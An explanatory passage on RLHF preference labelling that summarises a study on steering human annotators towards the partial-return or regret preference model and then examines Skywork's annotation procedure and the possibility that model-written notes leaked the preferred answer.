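Developers shape annotators' judgments all the time, mostly on purpose. For example, a guideline that puts correctness before formatting is meant to change what people choose. A *preference model* is the rule that a learning algorithm assumes people use to turn rewards into choices, such as the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers usually look for a rule that fits how people choose, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to choose as the rule assumes.

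One study used a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. One three-move path collects two coins while heading away from the goal and scores −1. Another heads straight for the goal and scores −3. Under the *partial return* rule, people compare the points earned on each path, so they prefer the first with probability 0.88. Under the *regret* rule, they compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play. The first path leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than the second, and those extra moves lose 4 more points than the coins gain, so people prefer the second path with probability 0.98. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret these choices, even if people make no mistakes.

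The team tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other:

- Displaying each path's partial return or regret beside it moved people's choices clearly towards the corresponding rule. About 40 people took part in each group.
- Teaching people to calculate the quantity themselves also worked for both rules, with ten people per group. When the team then switched to an unfamiliar game, the effect lasted for partial return but not for regret, possibly because calculating regret had tired people out.
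- Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which one people preferred, moved nine people significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

The rewards that the algorithm learned from these choices usually led to better play than those learned from a control group's choices. The one clear exception was the group that had learned to calculate partial return. They followed the rule closely, but the rewards learned from their choices were worse than the control group's. Getting people to follow a rule doesn't help if the resulting choices reveal too little about the reward. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage a third rule moved people significantly towards regret instead, so developers should test a question's wording before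 relying on it.

Unlike a pre-filled verdict, this kind of influence changes how people express their values but not the values themselves. The distinction is clear in the game, where the researchers told everyone how many points each event was worth. It is harder to maintain for a chatbot's answers, because annotators aren't told the reward and a guideline may well change what they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that the rules they compared mostly coincide when people judge single answers, so their results matter more for long conversations and multi-step tasks. The displayed quantities came from the true reward, which a real developer doesn't have. A reward model's score shown instead would be only an estimate, and people would probably follow it just as readily.

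Skywork's procedure combines wanted and unwanted influence. Its annotators had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run code to check it. Labels made without help produced a gain of 0.4 points, adding only notes written by a language model raised the gain to 1.1, and the full procedure raised it to 3.2. The search and code tools therefore don't account for the whole difference between the full procedure and unaided labeling. The same annotators worked on all three versions of the task, with different but similar sets of pairs.

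The notes described the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and which qualities the user probably wanted. They also included a guideline for judging that pair. A note like this can direct attention to what matters without naming a winner, much as the quotes did in the fact-checking experiments. But the language model wrote the notes for pairs that already had a preferred answer on record, so some notes may have contained hints about which one it was. The AI assistants that annotators consulted could also have told them which answer was better. To separate the value of the information from the effect of such verdicts, the team would have needed another group of annotators with the same tools, but with an assistant that reported facts and never picked a winner.
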